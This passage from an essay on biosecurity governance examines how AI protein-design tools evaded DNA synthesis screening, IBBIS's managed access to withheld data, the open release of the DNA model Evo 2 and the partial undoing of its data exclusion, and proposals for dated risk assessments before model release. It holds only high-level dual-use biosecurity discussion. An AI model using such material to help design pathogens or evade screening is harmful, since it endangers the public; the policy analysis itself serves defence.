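Many laboratories buy custom DNA from companies, many of which use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins or dangerous viruses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI tools could design altered versions of harmful proteins that this software often missed, and that updating the software helped it catch more of them.

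Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann had discovered the weakness in autumn 2023. They kept it secret until the people responsible had a fix, as security researchers do with a new software flaw. *When AI Meets Biology*, which Horvitz wrote for Microsoft, describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others. The team told the industry's international consortium about the problem and the updates in about July 2024, well over a year before *Science* published the paper.

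On a Microsoft Research podcast, *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025), Wittmann recalled that the team had written the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Some experts they consulted thought nobody should ever share such information, because an engineered virus could do catastrophic harm, while others thought nobody could build defences without it.

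In December 2024 the team posted a preliminary version that left out much of the data. Some readers who worked on protein design were pleased that it contained any concrete evidence, since earlier warnings about AI and biology had often included very little. But when the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details it had left out. Reviewers are supposed to ask for such details, so the team now faced the conflict between reproducibility and safety that the 2003 signatories had left unresolved.

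### How the access scheme works

The team's solution was managed access, with an outside body holding the withheld material. That body is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. The final paper contains much more than the preliminary version did, but the authors kept three kinds of material out of it. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, described them in order of increasing concern:

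| Withheld material | Why the authors were worried |
|---|---|
| The altered protein sequences | They would save a malicious person the work of producing them |
| The sequences together with the screening results | They would also show which ones the software had missed |
| The complete software used in the study | It would save a malicious person from having to assemble it |

The authors asked how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do with freely available tools. This is a sensible test, because withholding something that anyone can easily produce hinders honest researchers without protecting anyone. The test let them publish more than they had at first.

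A researcher who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS with proof of identity, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the researcher must sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

Alexanian said that IBBIS assumes most applicants should get access, then looks for reasons to exclude someone. The process is based partly on the checks that DNA companies already make on their customers. Applicants should normally belong to a recognisable institution, but those who don't can explain why. IBBIS gives reasons to anyone it refuses, and they can reply if they think it has made a mistake. These provisions reduce the risk that only people with prestige will get access, although a scientist at a famous university will presumably still have an easier time than one at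 an obscure laboratory in a poor country.

Horvitz's team gave IBBIS an endowment to store the material and run the scheme in perpetuity. The team took the idea from a Stanford study of AI that is meant to continue for a century. IBBIS can release material once the risk has subsided. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over. This is a big improvement on the usual promise that data are "available on request". When researchers asked for the data behind published trials, many authors, who were not paid to answer such requests, never replied.

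*Science* had to accept a paper whose complete evidence most readers would never see. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to deal with dangerous information. But it seems to have been an agreement about one paper, which the authors had proposed. That is much weaker than a rule *Science* imposes on authors who would rather publish everything, and there is no sign of other leading journals jointly adopting such a rule.

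IBBIS is also not entirely independent of the work it protects. Alexanian is the paper's second author, and the endowment came from the authors' side. A separate committee reviews the requests, and there is no reason to think that IBBIS would refuse access unfairly. But a scientist who suspects an error in the study must ask for the evidence from an organisation that helped write the paper. An organisation with no part in the research would be a more convincing holder of that evidence.

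### What has happened since

IBBIS does not seem to have published figures on how many people have applied, how many it has approved or how long applicants waited. There also seems to be no published replication that used the withheld material. So outsiders can't tell whether the scheme gives honest researchers what they need or whether it has kept anyone dangerous out, though the latter would be hard to measure even with good records.

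The clearest sign that the arrangement is still in use is a July 2026 paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which tested the updated screening software further. Its supplementary data were withheld, and readers were told to request access through IBBIS. A second journal, *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology*, has now accepted the arrangement. But 12 of the paper's 13 authors had also written the *Science* paper, so this is little evidence of whether other scientists find the scheme attractive.

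Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was discussing the use of a similar process with others who held potentially dangerous data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommends matching access to the level of risk and applies the idea to AI tools themselves. Teams that adopt the same approach should at least avoid spending a year and a half designing a scheme from scratch.

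### What an outside holder changed

In 2012 the editors wanted a secure channel and the US government said it was working on one, but no organisation was ready to run it. In 2025 the authors brought *Science* a complete arrangement, so the journal did not have to store the material, check applicants or enforce the agreements. Trial registries had similarly saved medical editors from having to run a database. Using a non-profit in Geneva also avoided the appearance that one government was deciding which foreigners could see important health research.

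The 2025 case had other advantages besides having a holder. Its authors wanted to withhold the material, whereas in 2012 a board asked two teams to remove parts of papers they had already written. Readers can also understand the protein paper's main finding without the sequences or the software. In the flu papers, the mutations were a large part of the finding, and laboratories in many countries that were watching for dangerous strains had a reason to want them.

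The timing was also better for the protein paper. DNA companies had their software updates before it appeared, so the people who needed the information most urgently already had it. Flu laboratories had no such early access. If IBBIS had existed in 2011, it would have had to assess applicants from health ministries and laboratories around the world, quickly and during a public controversy. IBBIS might have managed this, but the protein case was so much easier that the apparent success there is weak evidence either way.

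An outside holder can also do very little after a leak, because the agreement binds only the people who sign it. IBBIS could cut off a user who broke the terms, and perhaps sue, but it could not retrieve copies that strangers had downloaded. Each additional user therefore makes an irreversible leak more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved user has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the material, deliberately or because someone hacks their computer, and that these risks are independent. With five users, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 percent. With 50 users, it is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Real users may be much more careful, but a scheme still has to admit a fair number of people if other scientists are to check the work, and each additional user makes a leak more likely.

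Managed access is therefore probably better at delaying the spread of information than at keeping it secret permanently. A delay was useful in the protein case because screening companies can keep improving their software, which makes old sequences less useful to an attacker. James Diggans, a co-author who works for the DNA company Twist Bioscience, wanted researchers to repeat the study every six months, since the design tools it had tested were already two years old. A delay would have been less clearly useful for the flu papers, unless governments had used it to prepare vaccines or improve surveillance.

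People can also obtain withheld material without a leak, by recreating it themselves. The authors had assembled their software from freely available tools, so withholding it makes an attacker's work harder but not impossible. How much harder depends on the skill and effort needed to rebuild it, and AI may be reducing both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct biological tools from limited public information. Such reconstruction would undermine managed access even if every approved user kept the agreement.

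## Evo 2: a biological model released before its journal paper

The protein design team held back its most sensitive material before *Science* published the paper, but academic developers of biological AI models usually put the weights online, sometimes long before a journal accepts the paper. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, is a well-documented example. Its developers released it in February 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in March 2026.

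### What Evo 2 does

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Evo 2's developers trained it to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as chatbot developers train a model to predict the next word. The training data contained 9.3 trillion letters, including DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and humans, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

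A model that predicts letters well can also estimate how plausible a whole sequence is. If changing one letter makes a gene look much less plausible, the change is more likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to weed out harmful changes. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used this to predict the effects of mutations. For BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, the model was over 90 percent accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. It can also write new DNA by predicting one letter after another.

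Evo 2's developers came from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, the chip company NVIDIA, and several universities. On 19 February 2025 they posted a preprint, a paper put online before peer review. They also released the model's weights, its training data, and the code for training and running it, all under an open-source licence.

### What the developers left out

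The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. As they intended, Evo 2's predictions about proteins from human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make the model produce such proteins, the results were "effectively random".

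Brixi and colleagues released everything else so that other researchers could examine, reproduce and build on the model. They acknowledged that open models could also lead to accidents or misuse, and that someone might get around the exclusion by modifying Evo 2. Later research found that people can partly undo the exclusion, though *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats the durability of such exclusions in biological models generally as an open question.

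The team also consulted some of its critics. In August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues had argued in *AI and biosecurity* that developers' voluntary risk assessments were not enough. They pointed out that other scientists had modified the weights of Evo 2's predecessor, Evo 1, within weeks of its release. Three of the article's ten authors also co-wrote the Evo 2 preprint, and they helped the team plan the exclusion and test the model. They brought expertise, but as co-authors they were not independent assessors.

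Even so, the Evo 2 team was unusually careful. Only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, according to a survey cited in BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | The team downloads the genomes of animals, plants and other eukaryotes from a public database |
| The following months | It trains the model on more than 2,000 specialised chips, rented through a commercial cloud service |
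| 19 February 2025 | It releases the preprint, weights, code and data |
| April 2025 | Other scientists publish a critique of models of this kind |
| 4 March 2026 | *Nature* publishes the paper online |

The paper therefore appeared 378 days after the weights. According to a note added in March 2026 to Stanford University's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* (2025), the team spent that year in peer review while researchers around the world downloaded and used the model.

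Evo 1 was also released before its journal paper. Its weights were already public when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote about them in August 2024, and *Science* published the paper that November, according to Arc Institute's *Evo* (2024).

### What *Nature* could have asked for

To apply the 2005 rule to Evo 2, a journal would have needed an equivalent of trial registration. It would have to be a step that the team could easily complete before 19 February 2025, with someone else recording the date at the time.

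A journal could have required the team to register its training data before training began, including a list of what it planned to leave out. A registry like ClinicalTrials.gov could have dated the entry automatically. Anyone could then have compared the list with the data, but only because the team published the data. If a developer kept its training data secret, an editor would have to take its word for what it had excluded.

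The start of training is harder to date than the start of a trial, because a developer can begin training without telling anyone outside, while patients, hospitals and an ethics committee all know when a trial begins. The cloud company presumably had records of when Evo 2's team used its chips, so it could have confirmed the date. If a developer trained a model on its own computers, no outside company would have such records.

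A third possibility is a safety test before release. Evo 2's developers said they had followed voluntary commitments by scientists in their field, which include testing models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A journal could have asked for a dated report from an outside assessor. An editor can easily check that the report exists and predates the release, but needs an expert to judge whether the tests were any good. The medical editors had a similar problem with registrations that were on time but too vague to be useful.

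Evo 2 would probably have met all of these conditions. Its developers had a plan for the data, tested the model and had good results to report. The rule would have improved the public record, perhaps with a more independent assessment, but the developers would still have put the weights online.

Even the stricter system that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2024 would probably not have covered Evo 2. They wanted governments to require independent tests of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations, about 2% of that threshold. The proposal also covered smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that are not widely available, but Evo 2's data came largely from public databases.

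Some of the same people have since proposed acting earlier. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) want a government board to classify new data on dangerous viruses before AI developers can get it. Most biological data would remain unrestricted. Each request for restricted data would leave a dated record with a neutral body, which is closer to trial registration than anything a journal could check by itself. But researchers would have to follow the board's rules whether or not they wanted to publish, so the scheme would depend very little on journals.

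### What refusal would have achieved

If *Nature*'s editors had decided in March 2026 that Evo 2 was too dangerous to publish, they could have kept only the peer-reviewed account of it out of the journal. Users had already downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. The number of users is probably much smaller, since one person can download a model many times, but nobody could have retrieved all the copies.

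As with late trial registration, only the threat of refusing to publish the paper could have made a difference. If *Nature* had announced a rule in early 2024, the Evo 2 team would have known about it before releasing the weights.

Whether the team would have obeyed a journal rule depends on how much it wanted a journal paper. It had already gained a good deal of credit from the preprint, which other researchers had cited more than 200 times by the time *Nature* published the paper. But the team also spent about a year taking the work through peer review, even though anyone could already read it. This suggests that a *Nature* paper still mattered a lot to the developers, and that a journal rule could have had some influence on them. It would have had much less influence on a company that was content with a preprint.

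A stricter rule would forbid authors to release weights until the journal had accepted the paper. *Nature*'s decision would then have affected whether Evo 2's weights were released, but users would have waited a year for a model that the editors would probably have approved. The developers would also have lost the users' feedback, which Stanford credits with helping them refine the model. A team that disliked the delay could have taken the paper to a journal without the rule.

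Preprint servers post papers closer to a model's release than journals do, but they don't control the release either. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that researchers can use these servers to bypass stricter checks at journals. They also argue that neither journals nor bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, have meaningfully updated their policies on dangerous research since the rise of generative AI. They searched 52,713 bioRxiv preprints for the names of dangerous organisms, techniques and related terms, and found 2,361 matches. An AI model then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232 for possible risks.

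If the other matches were similar, that would be about 550 preprints in two years, which a small team of experts could read. The flags are rough, because no large group of experts checked them. Such a screen might also have missed Evo 2, whose abstract describes a general tool and names no dangerous virus. Even if bioRxiv had rejected the preprint, the team could have put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, which don't require a paper.

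### For and against releasing the weights

Openness let other scientists check the developers' claims. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, the April 2025 critique, objected that nobody had made any of Evo 2's generated genomes in a laboratory and tested them in living cells. It also suggested that some tests might only measure how well the model reproduced sequences similar to its training data.

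The developers later supplied some of the missing evidence. They reported that 16 of 285 designs for viruses that infect bacteria worked in the lab, and collaborators tested other designed DNA in mouse cells. The preprint's designs relied on predictions by other models, but the abstract of the journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), describes experimentally validated designs. Scrutiny after release may well have improved the paper, though the developers might have done these experiments anyway.

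Small laboratories gain the most from open weights because they can't afford to train such a model. One group used Evo 2 to build a compact model for studying how DNA folds. The Arc Institute says this cut the time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500. Others have applied Evo 2 to the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and farm animals. If the developers had approved each user individually, some of these projects might still have happened, but probably more slowly.

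Defensive research also benefits. Safety researchers could study how durable the exclusion was because they had the weights, and viruses that kill bacteria might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But the exclusion also hinders defence, since a model that performs badly on human viruses is of little help in designing vaccines against them.

The main argument for restraint is that a developer can't take back a model once it is released. Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model able to design a harmless virus for carrying a gene therapy might also help someone design a more dangerous one. They also thought academics were poorly placed to judge the risk, because academics face pressure to publish quickly and often know little about biosecurity. But they did not expect the models of that time to pose a substantial risk, and they wanted officials to favor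 openness by default.

Given those limits and the uses people have found for it, releasing Evo 2 was probably reasonable. The decision process was weaker, because the developers chose the precaution, tested it with their own co-authors and released the weights before any journal had approved the paper. Another team could follow the same steps with a much more capable model and make a worse judgement.

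### AlphaFold 3: a paper without its code

In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they interact with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The companies did not release the code or weights. Researchers could use the model free for non-commercial work through a website, which limited them to ten predictions a day and to certain molecules.

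In an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that the limits made it impossible to test one of the paper's central claims, about new drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, who signed the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 650 scientists had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and the total later passed 1,000, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

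*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Instead of code, the authors had supplied pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the program that a computer can't run. The letter's signatories estimated that turning it into a working program would take months.

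It's unclear how much biosecurity influenced the decision. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) says the company consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry. But it also says Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs with pharmaceutical companies, which gave the developers an obvious commercial reason to withhold the code.

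After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone can now download the code, but researchers must apply for the weights, which Google DeepMind grants at its "sole discretion". Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* reports that applicants need an academic affiliation and may use the weights only for non-commercial research. This is a form of managed access, but its conditions seem to protect Google's business at least as much as they protect the public.

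The dispute shows that a leading journal will accept a paper whose authors withhold a biological model, at least when they are as prominent as Google DeepMind. It also shows that this can be unpopular with other researchers. Wankowicz and colleagues thought a company could announce a product on its website, but should not get the prestige of a journal paper without letting others reproduce the work. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an article from ASBMB, an American society of biochemists, argued that the developers should have posted only a preprint until they were ready to release everything.

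These critics wanted *Nature* to do as the medical editors had and make authors disclose more by threatening to refuse their papers. Evo 2 provoked no comparable protest over access, since its developers had released everything before the journal had to decide. An editor who refused a paper because its authors had published their model's weights would be penalising them for doing what AlphaFold 3's critics had demanded, and would need peer reviewers from the same field to agree.

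## Which features of the registration rule carry over to dangerous models

A journal that wanted to influence how developers release biological models could require authors to withhold the weights, or it could leave that decision to them and require only that they file a dated risk assessment before release. The 2005 rule is a poor precedent for requiring authors to withhold weights but a fairly good one for requiring an assessment. The table lists seven things that helped the medical editors, with a judgment on whether each exists for AI models, could be built, or cannot be built.

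| What helped in 2005 | If journals require withholding | If journals require a dated assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Authors depended on a few journals | Exists for many academics; journals cannot create it for companies | The same |
| Complying meant filling in a form | Cannot be built, because withholding costs authors users and credit | Could be built |
| Anyone could check the registration date | Cannot be built for lasting secrecy | Could be built |
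| An outside registry was ready to use | Exists on a small scale at IBBIS, which holds material from two papers | Could be built |
| The definition of a trial was clear | Could be built only roughly, because someone must judge the danger | Could be built, by covering every biological model |
| A drug scandal put pressure on sponsors | Cannot be built to order | The same |
| A law already required some registration | Exists in part; could be extended | The same |

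### Who needs a journal

Journals have some influence over the developers who cause the most concern. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of a report by the research organisation RAND, said that drug and biotechnology companies already keep many of their tools and data to themselves. Guerra was more worried about openly available tools, including those from universities. University researchers need to publish papers, so a journal rule could affect them.

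But academics now get credit for openness too. Promotion committees took years to start recognising open-source software, and a University of Virginia researcher who serves on them thinks most still wouldn't count a managed-access release as a comparable achievement (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). A journal that told authors to withhold their weights would be asking them to give up part of their case for promotion, whereas registering a trial never required a similar sacrifice from honest investigators.

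Journals would also have to reverse their current practice. NTI, a security organisation that published a framework for managed access, reports that most scientific journals require authors to make data and tools openly available. Several developers told NTI that they had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* found that journals and reviewers rarely reject papers on safety or security grounds. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, only a minority of life science journals have written policies for assessing such risks, and editors eventually published the disputed papers on bird flu, the 1918 flu virus and making horsepox.

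There is at least one exception. In 2014, editors and authors removed information from two papers about a new botulinum toxin after consulting the US government, as Smith and Sandbrink (2022) recall in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*. So editors will sometimes withhold details when officials are involved and the danger is obvious, but this is much weaker than a standing rule.

Preprint servers might be easier to organise than journals, because there are only a few prominent ones. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that if one server flags a paper as dangerous, the others could agree not to post it until peer reviewers have seen it. At present, authors refused by one server can try another, as they can with journals. Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that bioRxiv turned down over public health concerns and arXiv later posted. Websites that host model weights are even closer to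 the point of release, and Hugging Face already lets developers require users to register and accept a licence. But a developer who dislikes a host's conditions can put the files on its own site.

### Deciding which models count

Under the medical editors' definition of a trial, an editor only had to check whether the investigators had assigned people to a treatment, without judging the study's danger or merit. A withholding rule needs someone to decide which models are dangerous, and experts are still working out how to do that. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index of 57 leading biological tools, which rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that someone should assess them case by case. An editor with a paper on an amber tool would still need someone to assess whether the tool was dangerous.

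NTI's framework rates models on four risk levels. Its example of level 2, or low risk, is a large model that was trained on many kinds of protein or DNA sequence and whose results nobody has tested in a laboratory. Evo 2 looked much like this when its developers released it. NTI would let anyone use such a model through a website or similar service, but would give the full model only to people who can show who they are and where they work. So even a low rating would have ruled out the release Evo 2's developers chose.

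A rating can also change after a model's weights are released. NTI treats laboratory confirmation that a model's new designs work as a possible reason to raise its risk level. Evo 2's developers obtained some of that confirmation only after releasing the model. For a more dangerous model, evidence that it should have stayed private could emerge after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled.

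Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local judgement. They criticise existing US policies for making scientists decide whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Yet their proposal sorts virus data into five levels according to what an AI system is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They call the levels preliminary, and want a government board to replace such phrases with lists of virus families, kinds of data and quantities. That might work for data, but it would be harder for models, whose abilities often become clear only through testing. They also acknowledge that some models need only a virus's genetic sequence to predict how well it will thrive. Where that is possible, restricting the more sensitive laboratory data would achieve less than they hope.

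A rule requiring a dated assessment can avoid most of this difficulty by covering every biological model, harmless or not, just as the registration rule covers harmless trials. Someone still has to judge the risk eventually, but the editor can tell whether the rule applies without doing so. A withholding rule this broad would close off the whole field.

### Ninety percent compliance

Registering trials differs from withholding models mainly in what happens when most people comply and a few don't. Suppose ten groups are each running a trial, and each independently obeys the registration rule with probability 0.9. On average, nine of the ten trials are registered, and each of those nine is useful to readers even though the tenth is missing.

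The useless drug from the first section shows how much readers gain from seeing most of the trials. When they saw only the three successful trials, the drug seemed to help seven more patients in every hundred. If they saw nine trials and missed one typical failure, the apparent benefit would be about a third of a patient per hundred, which is close to the true benefit of zero.

Suppose that ten groups each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and that each independently obeys a withholding rule with probability 0.9. The chance that nobody releases a model is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35 percent. In the other 65 percent of cases, at least one group puts its weights online, and the restraint of the others then protects hardly anyone. For a 90 percent chance of no release, each group would have to comply with probability 0.99.

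Even that would not be enough for long, because more groups can build a given model as training gets cheaper. If 20 groups each have a 0.99 chance of withholding it, the chance of no release falls to 82 percent. Compliance with journal rules is also far below 0.99. In 2018, 61 percent of the registered trials in the ICMJE's own member journals had been registered on time. If ten groups each had a 61 percent chance of withholding a model, the chance of no release would be under 1 percent.

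These figures are too pessimistic because they are calculated as if the groups decide independently. Groups in the same field share funders, reviewers and habits, so they are likely to behave alike. If each group complies with probability 0.9 and all ten always make the same choice, the chance of no release is 90 percent. The real chance is therefore probably between 35 and 90 percent, and a well-publicised rule might raise it by making restraint normal.

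A group can release a dangerous model in good faith. If ten careful teams assess the risk, their estimates will differ, and the team with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release the model. That team's estimate may be the lowest because it made the biggest mistake. A similar mistake in a trial registry affects only one entry, whereas releasing a dangerous model can cause wider harm.

### What a delay is worth

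A withholding rule that eventually fails may still do some good, because fewer people have the model in the meantime and those working on defences have time to prepare. How much time they have depends on how soon someone else releases an equivalent.

The best available estimates come from general-purpose models, for which researchers compare the leading closed systems with those whose weights anyone can download:

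- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026.
- On an index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.
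- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI placed the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the dangerous tasks SaferAI set.

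A developer who withholds a leading general-purpose model probably delays the open release of something similar by four to ten months. Even a delay that short can matter. The team that found the weakness in DNA screening needed ten months of confidential work before it could tell the whole industry about the problem and the updates. If a dangerous tool had been public from the start, DNA companies would have been exposed for those ten months. A six-month delay would have cut that to four, provided the companies knew what to fix and started at once. The delay achieves much less if nobody uses the time.

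These estimates measure the gap from when a company offers its closed model to customers, so a company that also kept the model from customers would gain more time. But the gap doesn't measure what a journal rule could add, because it depends on companies that release models without waiting for a paper.

Among specialised biological models, closed models may not be ahead of open ones. Academics often release the weights of their best models straight away, which leaves no months-long lead for a rule to protect. Drug companies may have better private models, but outsiders can't measure their lead.

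A released model can also become more dangerous over time. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that general-purpose AI may reduce the expertise people need to use advanced biological tools. In a few years, many more people might be able to operate a model that only a few hundred specialists can operate today.

### Secrecy leaves no record

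An editor can check whether a trial is in a registry, but no registry entry can confirm that a model's weights have stayed secret. Even if an editor searches Hugging Face and finds nothing, the developer could have emailed the files to colleagues, or a thief could have copied them. A breach is usually discovered only when the copies appear in public.

The timing also puts the editor at a disadvantage, as it did with the data sharing rule proposed in 2016, because a developer would have to keep withholding the weights for years after the paper came out. If the developer posted them the day after publication, the editor could retract the paper, but that would not recover any copies already downloaded.

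Journals have also tried to make authors disclose their use of AI, another duty that is hard to check. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, report that publishers began requiring disclosure within months of ChatGPT's release, and that every major publisher came to do so. Only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose any AI use, though it is widespread. Authors have a reason not to disclose it, because readers who learn that AI helped with a manuscript rate it 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The publishers acted faster than the medical editors had and in much greater numbers, so slow or patchy adoption can't explain the low disclosure rate. Castellacci and colleagues argue that voluntary norms work when breaking them has visible consequences and following them brings immediate benefits.

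Developers can make secrecy somewhat easier to supervise by keeping the model on their own computers. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposes letting people use a model through a controlled online service without giving them the files. The operator can then record requests, block users who break the rules, and remove an ability that proves dangerous. Shevlane argues that releasing only part of a model works badly, because users learn either too little to use it or enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produced its text, because they feared offensive output. Users either couldn't run it or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot.

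Structured access lets an outside auditor inspect things such as the operator's logs and security, but this doesn't prove that no copy has leaked. For sensitive virus data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hidden identifiers that would trace a leak to its source, and decoy records that would trigger an alarm if someone used them. They concede that the identifiers don't yet reliably survive editing. If no alarm goes off, that may mean that nobody has stolen the data or that the thief avoided the decoys.

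Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers with fabricated or badly documented data might invent a security concern to avoid sharing them. A journal that let researchers withhold material would therefore need reviewers who could examine it and an outside body like IBBIS to hold it afterwards.

### A dated assessment before release

Smith and Sandbrink's own proposal is much closer to the 2005 rule. They would use preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before they start work. In risky fields, the registration platform would ask for details of a hazard assessment, and journals would encourage compliance by asking for evidence of the assessment when researchers submit a paper. As under the 2005 rule, researchers would take a small step at the start to protect their chance of publication later.

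They also suggest using registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the work begins and promises to publish the outcome if the researchers follow the plan. The editor could add a biosecurity expert to the reviewers, and that expert might recommend a safer method or advise against the project. The journal would then be involved before the dangerous result existed, unlike the bird flu editors and *Nature* with Evo 2.

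Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge the problem that risky biology is often exploratory, so researchers can't say in advance what they will find. Training a large model is probably easier to plan, because the team has to choose its data, rent or reserve computers, and decide what to leave out before it begins.

A single dated entry could cover the training data registration and outside safety test discussed for Evo 2, along with the abilities the developers expect and their plan for releasing the weights. Partial compliance would do little harm, because if only nine of ten assessments were filed, those nine would still be useful. Others could learn from them which precautions developers had taken and, later, whether the predictions had been right.

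Even a very alarming assessment doesn't stop a developer from releasing the model. A journal could go further and refuse papers from authors who released a model against the assessor's advice. Before a release, this would give cautious members of the team a strong argument against it. But the rule would then depend on the assessor's judgement, and developers would have a reason to look for a lenient assessor.

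Empty assessments are a more likely failure. Drug companies once registered trials of an unnamed "investigational drug", and AI developers could similarly write that they had considered misuse and found the risk low. By 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported the idea but feared that the statements would become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Standard questions would help a little. RAND is developing a calculator into which developers would enter a model's characteristics and release plans to estimate its risk. RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate, which is sensible because a developer could enter answers that understate the risk.

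A good assessment has the opposite problem, because its details could help someone misuse the model. The "lockbox" that the medical editors discussed in 2005 but never adopted would suit this case. A registry could publish the date and a short description, and show the rest only to editors and assessors. Or the developer could publish only a checksum, a short code computed from the assessment file. Altering the file changes the code, so an editor who later received the assessment could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

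### Who would run the registry

No registry comparable to ClinicalTrials.gov is ready for biological models. RAND's planned observatory would track new tools and publish summaries of their risks, with fuller assessments for trusted government users. But as described, RAND would find and rate the tools itself, so developers could not use the observatory to file a dated entry before release.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government set up a registry for the most advanced AI models. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it, giving its size, training data, computing power and test results, and then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The registry would not license models or impose safety standards, so, like a trial registry, it would record what developers were doing without approving it. McKernon and colleagues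 set the threshold for registration high enough to exclude the models that existed when they wrote. Such a registry could miss many specialised biological models, which tend to be far smaller.

AI researchers are also less used to registering their plans than medical researchers were in 2005. Medicine had almost 30 years of campaigning for trial registration behind it when the editors acted. NeurIPS held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but such initiatives attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI journals and conferences to make preregistration compulsory, mainly so that governments can rely on the results. They note that AI venues don't require it now and would have to agree to do so.

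The registration rule also had public pressure behind it from the paroxetine affair. There seems to have been no similar scandal over a biological model, and Guerra told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds have not been crossed. The one big public protest about a biological model in a journal, over AlphaFold 3, was against secrecy. Supporters of withholding may have to wait for a disaster to get the public pressure the medical editors had, which would defeat much of the purpose of withholding.

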